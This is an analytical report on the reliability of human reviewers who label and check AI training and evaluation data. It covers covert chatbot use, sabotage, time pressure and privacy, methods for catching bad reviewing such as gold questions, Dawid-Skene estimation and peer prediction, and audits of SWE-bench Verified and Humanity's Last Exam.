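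- The participant pasted text at least once for every open-ended question.
- The participant admitted to using AI.

Two researchers also read the answers and judged who had used AI. They agreed with each other fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72. Of the people they suspected, 80% had also met one of the three conditions, but they missed some others who had met one. Nobody knew for certain who had used AI, so the 80% figure shows how far two imperfect methods agree.

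Fast work was a poor sign of AI use. Suspected AI users took a median of 607 seconds and everyone else took 372, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.118). In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 of the 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers said they had seen AI-written ones, and 28 of those 44 had treated unusually fast work as a sign. A very fast answer may still be careless, but a developer who looks only for fast work could miss many people who use AI.

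Xu and Malkin found a very large difference between two recruitment sites, Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. They also list several earlier estimates, which vary partly because the researchers measured different things:

| People | Task | Evidence of AI use | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific participants, 2025 | Five-minute survey | Pasting or admission | 8% |
| Mechanical Turk workers, 2025 | The same survey | Pasting or admission | 83.7% |
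| Mechanical Turk workers, earlier study | Summarising text | A classifier and typing records | 33% to 46% |
| Online survey participants | Survey | Admission | 34% |
| Focus group participants | Discussion | Similarity between texts | About 21% |

None of these people were training AI models, and contractors who face dismissal may behave differently. The Mechanical Turk figure for 2025 also comes from only 49 people, and 40.8% of them had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or been the same person. Developers still can't assume that people on any given site are answering for themselves, but these results don't show that 84% of AI training data comes from chatbots.

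Small questions make secret AI use harder to detect. A contractor in Project Lily writes a summary and a critique, which a second person can read for signs of AI. A reviewer who only clicks "supported" or "not supported" leaves no prose to examine and has no reason to paste in text. The developer could record whether the reviewer copied the question, but the reviewer could take a screenshot instead.

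Blocking copy and paste does not fully prevent AI use, even for written answers. When Xu and Malkin tried this with 51 Mechanical Turk workers, they estimated that at least 27.5% may still have used AI. The share of poor answers, which included "yes" or "no" to open-ended questions and irrelevant replies, was 29.4%. Asking people not to use AI may work better on a site with more careful participants. None of the 50 Prolific participants asked not to use AI were suspected of it, compared with four of the 50 who were not asked, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

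Reviewers who secretly consult the same chatbot also stop being independent. When three independent reviewers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is wrong on only about 2.8% of claims. If each has a 30% chance of asking the same chatbot, which is also right 90% of the time, the majority is wrong on about 4.4%. If that chance is 84%, the error rate rises to 9.5%, so the developer pays three people for little more accuracy than one would provide.

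A developer who openly uses a model judge at least knows which model gave each verdict and can have people check a sample. But if those people secretly ask the same model for their answers, they will approve its mistakes, and the check will make the model look more accurate than it is.

### Careless and hostile answers

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or picked the worst one to sabotage the training. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating responses. This is one anonymous account, so it shows that such behaviour is possible, but not that it is common or that it damaged any model.

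Other reviewers can outvote a saboteur only if they rate the same responses. If each person rates different responses, the saboteur's bad answers weaken the overall pattern that a reward model learns. Suppose careful reviewers choose the better of two bus reports 80% of the time. If 10% of the reviewers choose at random instead, the better report is chosen 77% of the time. If that 10% judge as accurately as the careful reviewers but choose the report they think is worse, the figure is 74%. Sabotage therefore lowers it by six percentage points, twice as much as guessing does.

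Having several people check each claim offers more protection, but one bad reviewer can cancel the benefit of a panel of three. If one reviewer guesses and the other two are careful, the majority is right 90% of the time, the same as a single careful reviewer. If one reviewer instead reverses their honest answer, the majority is right 82.8% of the time, and the developer would do better to pay one careful person.

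Carelessness can also be hard to separate from secret AI use. In the drone survey, only 67.4% of suspected AI users correctly answered a simple comprehension question, compared with 90.9% of everyone else. Current chatbots answered it easily, so Xu and Malkin think some people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions without paying attention. A test question can catch these people, but might not catch someone who used a chatbot for everything.

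### Short time limits

Honest reviewers also make mistakes when they have too little time. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025, and interviewed 15 of them. About 69% had to meet estimated times for their tasks, and more than half of this group said the estimates were often too short for accurate work. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason.

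The researchers tested the survey with union members, then recruited people through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The survey also asked workers about accuracy rather than measuring it. It is therefore better evidence that these problems exist across several vendors than of how common they are or how many errors they cause.

The interviews give more detail about how a time limit can cause an error. A worker for Telus, another vendor, described having five minutes to decide whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video was three hours long. If the worker spent ten minutes, they were paid for only five. At $14 an hour, the wage other Telus workers reported, this would cut their effective pay to $7 an hour. The worker could avoid that by judging the video without watching most of it.

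A former Outlier worker similarly described having five minutes to read an essay, grade it and write feedback. On some other projects, a task expired when its time ran out, and the worker got no pay for the time already spent. If a reviewer needs 12 minutes to read the bus report, a five-minute limit means they have to judge it after reading less than half.

Splitting work into small questions could help here, because they vary less in how long they take. A vendor can estimate the time needed to check a price more easily than it can set one limit for both a short clip and a three-hour video. But a vendor can still set too short a limit for a small task. One worker on Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she checked facts all day, with five minutes for each task and close monitoring of her speed. Checking a claim can take anywhere from two minutes to 20, and a reviewer who loses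 pay on the hard ones has a reason to guess.

### Unclear standards and thin training

Only 14% of the workers in the survey found their employer's performance measures completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Some said that nobody explained why their work had failed a check, so they couldn't learn from the mistake. Nearly a third had been suspended, usually without pay. One former Outlier worker lost access for three months after receiving a notice about breaking community guidelines, and returned only because a manager intervened. The worker suspected that an automated system had made a mistake.

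These penalties can encourage reviewers to give the answer they think the vendor expects instead of their own, especially when people can reasonably disagree. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reports that GlobalLogic expected content moderators to maintain 97% accuracy. A reviewer might manage that when matching prices to a price list. But the contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other only about 73% of the time when comparing responses. If "accuracy" meant agreeing with another reviewer on such comparisons, almost nobody could reach 97% by answering honestly. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that their projects were subjective but that the company liked to call them objective.

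Workers also complained about training. About 15% considered theirs highly effective, 49% moderately effective and 36% not effective. Almost half (46%) said they received tasks without adequate training several times a week or more. The union's headline figure, that 87% regularly receive such tasks, includes people who said this happened only "sometimes". A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said that the instructions did not cover the range of AI responses that raters had to judge, even though raters had to meet the 97% target. One fact-checker guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of all bad work.

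Reviewers can sometimes make up for bad instructions by asking colleagues what a rule means. This became harder in 2025 at GlobalLogic, which had about 1,400 raters on its Google contract. Fraizer reports that the company banned using its social channels during working hours, two weeks after union members used them to circulate a survey about pay and conditions. It later stopped content moderators from asking each other too many questions. GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google said that the raters work for Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company, and that Hitachi is responsible for their conditions.

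A majority vote works best when reviewers decide independently, so there is good reason to stop them from discussing individual answers. But they can discuss what a rule means without discussing how to answer a particular question. If three reviewers understand "supported" differently, preventing them from discussing the word leaves that disagreement unresolved.

High turnover makes it harder for reviewers to gain experience. The workers in the union's survey had typically been with their employer for a year. AFP reported that almost 250 people lost their jobs at GlobalLogic in September 2025, after several had complained about differences in pay. By contrast, many of the menu company's workers had stayed for years.

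### Reviewers without the right knowledge

As models improve, developers need more people who can judge specialist answers, but they don't always give those answers to specialists. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relies on internal guidance seen by the news site TechCrunch, GlobalLogic used to let people rating Google's chatbot skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics. In late 2024, Google allegedly told the company to stop allowing this.

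According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, raters were supposed to judge the parts they understood. This is an incomplete form of splitting. A reviewer who understands the grant rules in the bus report but knows nothing about batteries can usefully check the grant, but someone else then needs to check the batteries. If the first reviewer rated the whole report, the rating would suggest that they had judged both.

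Vendors can also fail to recruit the experts they promise. The best-known example is Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" programme, which helped train Google's AI systems. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises an investigation by the business magazine Inc. into events between March 2023 and April 2024. The evidence has three parts:

- **Internal documents:** The programme received large amounts of "spam", which included gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. Supervisors received advice to check submissions with an AI detector called ZeroGPT.
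- **Former contractors:** Many contributors lacked the advanced degrees that the work required, and nobody checked. A former manager said that one team had received 800 spammers at once, and that there were too few people to track them all down. Some spammers still got paid, and some who got caught returned by disguising their location.
- **Scale's response:** A spokesperson said that the story contained many inaccuracies and that the documents showed Scale had safeguards to remove spam before customers received the data.

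The documents are good evidence that Scale received a lot of bad work, but they don't show how much of it reached Google. The events are more than two years old, so Scale's checks may have changed.

Even a vendor that verifies its contributors needs to know who is using their accounts. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters posed as buyers and sellers of Outlier accounts on Facebook and WhatsApp. A man with a Kenyan phone number asked a reporter using a Spanish identity to help him open an account. He planned to disguise his location by routing his internet traffic through a Spanish home address. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification.

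The reporters also advertised for people to work on an existing account for 40% of its earnings. Six people in Kenya discussed the offer, and one said that a Canadian account owner already gave him half. He and another worker provided images of accounts they said they had used. When the reporters tried to buy an account, they paid $100 and received nothing. The investigation shows an active market with some fraudulent sellers, but it doesn't show how many Outlier accounts are used by someone other than the person who registered them.

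AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who had signed up were the ones doing the work. Outlier did not answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass an identity check, and that it monitors behaviour, investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary. One of the people in Kenya complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, which suggests that its checks catch some of this activity.

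Someone who works through another person's account may be competent, but the developer can't rely on the qualifications attached to that account. The problem is more serious for small judgements, where the developer pays for several independent answers. If one person controls three accounts, they could cast all three votes on the same claim, and their mistakes would look like unanimous agreement.

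### Who reads users' conversations

When the material comes from real users, each additional reviewer is another person who may read something private. Contractors on Project Lily don't see usernames, and OpenAI told 404 Media that a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information from conversations before contractors see them. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous references. According to their guide, contractors must report any personal information they find.

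However, Cox saw prompts that still contained sensitive information, including some in which users had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation private. Some prompts appeared below a "user memories summary" that described what the person had used ChatGPT for and sometimes where they might live. Anthropic also confirmed to 404 Media that it uses human review to improve its models.

Contractors on Meta's AI projects have described similar problems. Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* reports on Business Insider's interviews with four people who worked through Outlier and Alignerr. They said they repeatedly saw users' names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some users had typed these details into the chat, and in other cases Meta had supplied them alongside it. One worker said more than half of the thousands of chats they reviewed each week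 contained personal information.

Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits what contractors see and has rules for handling any personal information they come across. It also said that contractors on projects to personalise its AI may see certain personal information, as its privacy policies allow. Meta therefore did not contradict the workers' main claim, but it didn't confirm how often they saw such information.

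Vendors' own documents can leak too. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider found 85 Scale documents that anyone with the link could open. They contained thousands of pages of instructions, training data and other project material.

Splitting a review into small judgements limits what each reviewer learns about the user. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for advice about a dispute at work and mentions an illness. A reviewer who checks one claim about employment law may not need to know about the illness, or even that a real person asked. A reviewer who judges whether the whole response was helpful needs to read the user's message, including the mention of the illness.

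But splitting can also increase the number of readers. If a response contains 20 claims and a different group of three people checks each one, 60 people see some part of the response, compared with three if each reviewer judges the whole response. A private detail that appears in only one claim still has just three readers, but all 60 people can read about the illness if the developer attaches the user's original message to every question.

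The developer could remove the user's message, but reviewers need it to answer some questions. A reviewer can check how long an employee has to file a complaint without knowing who asked. But to judge whether advice was safe for someone with a particular illness, the reviewer has to know about the illness, which may be the detail the user least wants a stranger to see.

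## Methods for catching and correcting bad reviewing

### Gold questions

Gold questions, whose answers the developer already knows, catch most people who guess. Someone who guesses on ten yes-or-no questions gets eight or more right about 5% of the time. With 20 questions, they get 16 or more right 0.6% of the time.

Gold questions are much less effective at catching reviewers who paste them into a capable model. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked people and models to decide whether "they" in a Reddit comment meant a group, an unspecified person or one specific person. The best model was right 94.5% of the time, while crowd workers who said they had English language skills were right 68.5% of the time. This table shows how often people of varying accuracy would pass a test with an 80% pass mark.

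| Reviewer | Right on each question | Passes with 10 questions | Passes with 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two answers | 50% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Works honestly, finds the task hard | 68.5% | 34% | 20% |
| Works honestly and accurately | 90% | 93% | 96% |
| Pastes questions into a strong model | 94.5% | 99% | Over 99% |

If the gold questions were as hard as Hartmann's, the test would exclude most honest workers but almost nobody who used the model. A developer can look for questions that people answer correctly and current models get wrong, but would have to keep replacing them as models improve. Vendors such as Mercor remove contractors they catch using AI, but a correct answer to a gold question gives a vendor no reason to suspect anyone.

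The mix of right answers among the gold questions also matters. Hajipour, Jalali and colleagues (2024) point out in *A System Design Perspective for Business Growth* that if the right answer to every gold question is "true", a worker can pass by always answering "true". A developer who picked gold questions at random from decent bus reports would have nearly the same problem. If nine in ten claims are true, someone who always clicks "supported" will get about nine in ten right. Making half of the gold claims false would reduce that person's score to five in ten.

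Some developers tie pay to gold questions. In an earlier scheme that Hajipour and colleagues adapted, each correct gold answer multiplies a worker's bonus, a single wrong one cuts it to the minimum, and skipping a question leaves it unchanged. If a correct answer multiplies the bonus by 1.25 and the minimum is zero, a worker should answer only when more than 80% sure, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. This discourages guessing, but someone with 99 correct answers could lose the whole bonus on the next question, so Hajipour and colleagues softened the penalty. They also advise against showing all the gold questions together, because workers would see their credit stop rising afterwards, and a dishonest worker could use that to work out which questions count.

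Finally, the developer's answer to a gold question may be wrong or based on unclear instructions. Many of Hartmann's participants treated "everyone" and "no one" as unspecified individuals, although the instructions classed both words as plural. Their comments led Hartmann to revise the categories. If good reviewers often fail the same gold question, the developer should check the question before penalising them.

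### Estimating error rates without known answers

Gold questions take an expert's time to prepare and a reviewer's time to answer, and they produce no new labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without them. They were interested in patients' medical records, where several doctors may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. For claims in a set of bus reports, the method works as follows:

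1. For each claim, take the share of reviewers who marked it as supported as a first estimate of the chance that it is true.
2. For each reviewer, use those estimates to calculate how often they reject true claims and how often they accept false ones.
3. Estimate each claim's chance of being true again, giving more weight to reviewers with lower error rates and allowing for how common true claims are.
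4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Step 3 starts with the odds that a claim is false before anyone has checked it. It then multiplies them by one ratio for each reviewer:

ratio = chance of the reviewer's answer if the claim is false / chance of that answer if it is true

Suppose one reviewer, who is right 95% of the time, marks claim 7 as false, and two others, who are each right 60% of the time, mark it as true. The first reviewer's mark multiplies the odds that the claim is false by 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, and each of the other marks multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. If the claim was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, the odds that it is false are now 19 × 0.67 × 0.67, or about 8.4 to 1. That is a probability of about 89%, although a majority vote would have called the claim true. It would take eight of the weaker reviewers to outweigh the stronger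 one.

The starting odds matter a lot. If nine in ten claims are true, the same three answers give only a 48% chance that claim 7 is false, so the developer should probably ask another reviewer.

Like the weighted votes that Snow and colleagues tested, the method gives no weight to reviewers who guess and can use answers even from those who are usually wrong. Passonneau and Carpenter explain in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014) that the method also cancels out habits that have nothing to do with the truth. For example, a reviewer who clicks "supported" on 90% of claims, whether or not they are true, has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.9, or 1, so their answers get no weight. Reviewers who are too strict or too lenient can still be useful, because the method adjusts for their habits.

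Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to the meanings of 45 words in context, with up to 25 crowd workers labelling each sentence. It assigned labels with high confidence to most sentences, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. The crowdsourced data cost less than half as much as the conventional approach. But the method calculated these confidence levels itself, and it assumed that workers' mistakes were independent of one another for any given true answer.

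The method fails if most reviewers share an error. Suppose five people check the claims in many bus reports. Four secretly use the same chatbot, which is right 90% of the time, and the fifth checks carefully and is right 95% of the time. The four always agree, so the method treats the chatbot's answers as the truth and rates all four as perfect. The careful reviewer agrees with them on 86% of claims and gets the worst rating.

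*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes this problem in AI models. The researchers used the Dawid-Skene method to estimate the highest rate at which two models could agree on a wrong answer. The estimate could fall below the rate they measured, because the method can count agreement on a false claim as evidence that the claim is true. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, where nine model judges shared many mistakes, the method performed about as well as majority voting. It scored 70.7% on one dataset, compared with 72.0% for majority voting, and 89.5% on another, compared with 88.7%. There was almost no difference on the other two datasets.

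Reviewers who secretly use different chatbots may also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *JABER* (2026) proposes a method that keeps two explanations for agreement, that the label is right or that the reviewers share a bias, and updates both as more judgements arrive. A developer still needs evidence from outside the group to tell which explanation is correct, such as gold answers from an expert who checked the original documents.

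### Second review and adjudication

In adjudication, two reviewers answer separately, and a third person, usually more experienced, settles their disagreements. A developer can use this instead of calculating which reviewer is probably right.

Suppose the two reviewers are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently. They will disagree on 18% of claims and both be wrong on 1%. If the adjudicator settles 95% of disagreements correctly, the final error rate is 1.9%. This takes about 2.2 judgements per claim, whereas a majority vote of three such reviewers takes three judgements and is wrong 2.8% of the time.

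But if half of each reviewer's mistakes are on claims that mislead them both, the final error rate rises to 5.7%. The two reviewers agreed on most of the claims that are still misjudged, so the adjudicator never saw those claims. As with model judges, checking a random sample of agreed answers would show how often this happens.

A second reviewer who sees the first answer, as at the menu company, may be influenced by it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes one way to reduce this influence. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks for testing models, an automated filter marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. Five software engineers then reviewed each marked task, forming their own judgement from the task, its tests and a reference solution before they looked at the automated analysis. They passed disagreements on for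 further review. The engineers found 249 broken tasks. A parallel review, in which AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final decision, found 200.

Adjudication works less well when both reviewers have good reasons for their answers. If they disagree about whether the council should buy electric buses, the adjudicator simply adds a third opinion. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which corrected a set of exam questions for AI models, handled hard cases better. Two teams of experts repaired each faulty question separately, and a third group chose one version or combined them. If the third group couldn't establish the right answer, it labelled the question "uncertain" and recorded the expertise needed to resolve it.

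### Paying reviewers for agreement

When nobody knows the right answers, a developer could pay reviewers a bonus for agreeing with each other, but this can reward them for hiding errors. Suppose 19 in 20 claims are true and every reviewer is right 90% of the time. If a claim looks false to one reviewer, the next one still has a 64% chance of marking it as supported. The first reviewer can therefore expect to earn more by answering "supported".

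In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a solution called peer prediction. It turns each reviewer's answer into a forecast of a colleague's answer, then pays the reviewer according to how accurate the forecast is. In this example:

1. A reviewer marks a claim as supported or not supported.
2. The system calculates the chance that a colleague will answer "supported". This is 90% if the first reviewer answered "supported" and 64% if they answered "not supported".
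3. The system compares that forecast with the colleague's actual answer and pays the first reviewer.

One suitable payment rule is:

payment = 1 − (outcome − forecast)²

The outcome is 1 if the colleague answers "supported" and 0 otherwise. A reviewer who thinks the claim is false earns 0.77 on average by saying so and 0.71 by lying, because the honest answer produces a more accurate forecast. If everyone else is honest, each reviewer earns the most by being honest too, which economists call an equilibrium.

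But there are other equilibria. If all the reviewers click "supported" without reading anything, each earns 0.99 per claim, compared with an average of 0.89 when they are all honest. This equilibrium is called uninformative because the answers no longer depend on the claims. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues found that players in a repeated online game with peer prediction learned to coordinate on uninformative answers. Most players were honest when their pay did not depend on matching others.

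Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a fix in 2013 that uses many questions at once:

bonus = rate of agreement on the same question − rate of agreement between answers to different questions

If everyone always clicks "supported", both rates are 100% and the bonus is zero. Honest reviewers in the example agree on 82% of shared claims, while their answers to different claims match 76% of the time, so they earn the difference, a bonus of 0.06. The calculation resembles kappa's correction for chance. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues extended this approach in 2016 to questions with more than two answers.

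The fix removes the reward for answering without looking at the question, but it doesn't stop reviewers from all using the same shortcut. Suppose they all consult the same chatbot, which is as accurate as they are. They then agree on every shared claim, while their answers to different claims still match 76% of the time, so their bonus is 0.24. That is about four times what they would earn by reading the claims themselves.

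### Staking money on a verdict

Some companies want reviewers to risk their own money. Stone (2026), chief executive of the data company Sapien, describes its system in *Proof of Quality*. The person who does the work and each validator who checks it put down a deposit, called a stake. Validators first submit their verdicts in a coded form that nobody can read and that prevents later changes. They reveal their verdicts after everyone has submitted. According to Sapien's *Proof-of-Quality* page, the system weights each verdict by the money staked on it. Validators whose verdicts match the result earn a reward, and the others lose some of their stake. A blockchain, which is a shared public record, stores each judgement and who made it.

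Stone claims that hiding the verdicts produces "genuine independent judgment". It stops validators from copying each other within the system, but they could still agree on an answer elsewhere or use the same chatbot. Sapien also lets AI agents act as validators, unless the customer asks for people only.

A larger problem is that the system rewards reviewers for agreeing with the result, even when the result is wrong. If the three people who checked claim 7 had staked equal amounts, the two weaker reviewers would have won and the careful one would have lost money. Stone expects good reviewers to stake more and so gain more influence, but wealthy or overconfident reviewers can also stake more. He acknowledges that large stakeholders could dominate, and says Sapien is considering limits on their influence. In February 2026 the system was running on a test network. His article gives no figures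 for the accuracy of the system's labels.

*Decentralized Data Collection and Labeling at Scale* (Barragan, 2025) reports a trial by Sahara AI, another company that uses blockchain, in which more than 10,000 participants reviewed each other's work for points instead of staking money. The company checked a random sample of the research answers that reviewers had accepted, and 92% passed. The sample included no rejected answers, so it doesn't show how much good work the reviewers rejected. Some of the questions also asked for opinions, such as the best outfit for a date, for which accuracy is hard to define.

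Barragan was also concerned that participants might approve each other's poor work, which an agreement bonus would not discourage. Sahara AI used entry quizzes, bans and its own checks to limit this. It later introduced faster bans. On a task requiring 80% accuracy, a worker who made two errors in the first five answers would be removed immediately. This rule would remove 81% of people guessing on yes-or-no questions, but also 8% of reviewers who are normally right 90% of the time.

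### What poor vetting costs

Hartmann's pronoun study shows how weak recruitment can raise a developer's costs. Hartmann hired 41 crowd workers through Prolific, all of whom had listed English-language skills, and paid them £15 an hour, a high rate for the site. Hartmann later discarded the answers of 23 workers but still had to pay them, so the cost rose from $40.98 per 100 examples to $93.33 per 100 usable examples.

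The rule for discarding people partly explains the increase. Hartmann first removed anyone who scored below chance on four check questions, then kept only the better-performing half of the rest, so even a very good group would have lost half its members. The same rule removed five of the seven local students who also did the task, but Hartmann's figure for the students, $68.75 per 100 examples, includes all seven. Adjusted for discarded work, it would be about $241. The study therefore shows how quickly discarding work raises costs, but not that local students were cheaper.

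The checks before and during the work were weak. Workers who said they had English skills were no more accurate than those who didn't (68.5% and 69.0%), so the recruitment filter had no measurable effect on accuracy. Four check questions with three possible answers each are also too few, because someone guessing would score above chance 41% of the time. A short paid test before the main task would have cost less than paying each person for an hour of unusable work, although someone using a chatbot might have passed it.

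### Two test sets that experts had checked

Two well-known test sets show what extensive review can miss. They are useful evidence about reviewing because their creators described how people checked them, and others later examined the results. However, developers use test sets to measure models, not to train them, so the errors in these sets do not show how many errors training data contains.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. A model receives a description of a problem and changes the code, and a program then runs tests that the model has not seen. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 experienced developers reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks, after passing a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three of them separately judged whether each task's description gave enough information and whether its tests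 would reject valid solutions. They rated the severity of each flaw from 0 to 3, and OpenAI kept the highest rating, so one person's objection was enough to remove a task. The review eliminated 68.3% of the candidates.

This is close to the method of small judgements because it uses narrow questions, three independent answers and a strict rule for combining them. Epoch AI later estimated that only 5% to 10% of the remaining tasks were flawed, partly because three people had reviewed each one.

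In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported more flaws in a later audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the tasks seriously flawed. This is not the rate for the full set, because OpenAI had chosen tasks that o3 often failed. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the 500 tasks in the full set were flawed.

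In one flawed task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the description. A model could fix the problem and still fail because it chose another name. To notice this, a reviewer had to imagine correct solutions that differed from the original programmer's. The first reviewers weren't necessarily experts in the projects, whereas the auditors began with tasks that a capable model kept failing.

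The original pool also had so many flawed tasks that even a good filter could leave many of them in. Suppose 700 of 1,000 tasks are flawed, and each of three reviewers has an independent 60% chance of noticing a flaw. All three will miss about 45 of the flawed tasks. Even if they reject none of the good ones, 13% of the tasks they keep will be flawed.

After the audit, OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that advice when it estimated, from the later review by five engineers and AI agents, that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

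The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote questions, with $500,000 in prizes for the best. Reviewers with graduate degrees reviewed each promising question one to three times, and organisers and expert reviewers then approved the final selection. Reviewers mainly checked whether questions followed the guidelines, and the organisers did not expect them to verify the full accuracy of each solution.

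The organisers later had students from leading American universities solve samples of 200 questions. After two rounds of checks and corrections, the organisers estimated that experts would disagree with the official answer to 15.4% of the public questions. In biology, chemistry and health the figure was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed. Several times, only one reviewer knew of an old paper or basic concept that supported the official answer. A count based on single objections would therefore include some good questions.

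Zhai and colleagues examined all 2,500 questions. They kept 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revised and uncertain questions make up 73% of the total, but many revisions corrected only the explanation or the formatting. About half of the official answers in these two groups were fully valid, and the rest were wrong or hard to verify. One question asked how often a language model would accept its own draft words under a method for speeding up text generation. The official answer was less than 100%, because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware, but in theory the answer is exactly 100%.

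After the revisions, models scored about 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average. Zhai and colleagues used models to help find and repair faulty questions, which may have pushed some revisions towards answers that models already gave. Experts made the final decisions, but a fully independent check would need people who had not seen the models' answers.

The organisers' selection method probably made errors more common. Several AI models had to fail a question before any person reviewed it, and about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts met this condition. A question with a wrong official answer passes this test easily, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong official answers and all of them passed. These 3,500 questions would make up 27% of those sent to reviewers, who had no instruction to check every solution. A developer who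 collects training examples by keeping the questions its model gets "wrong" would concentrate errors in the same way.
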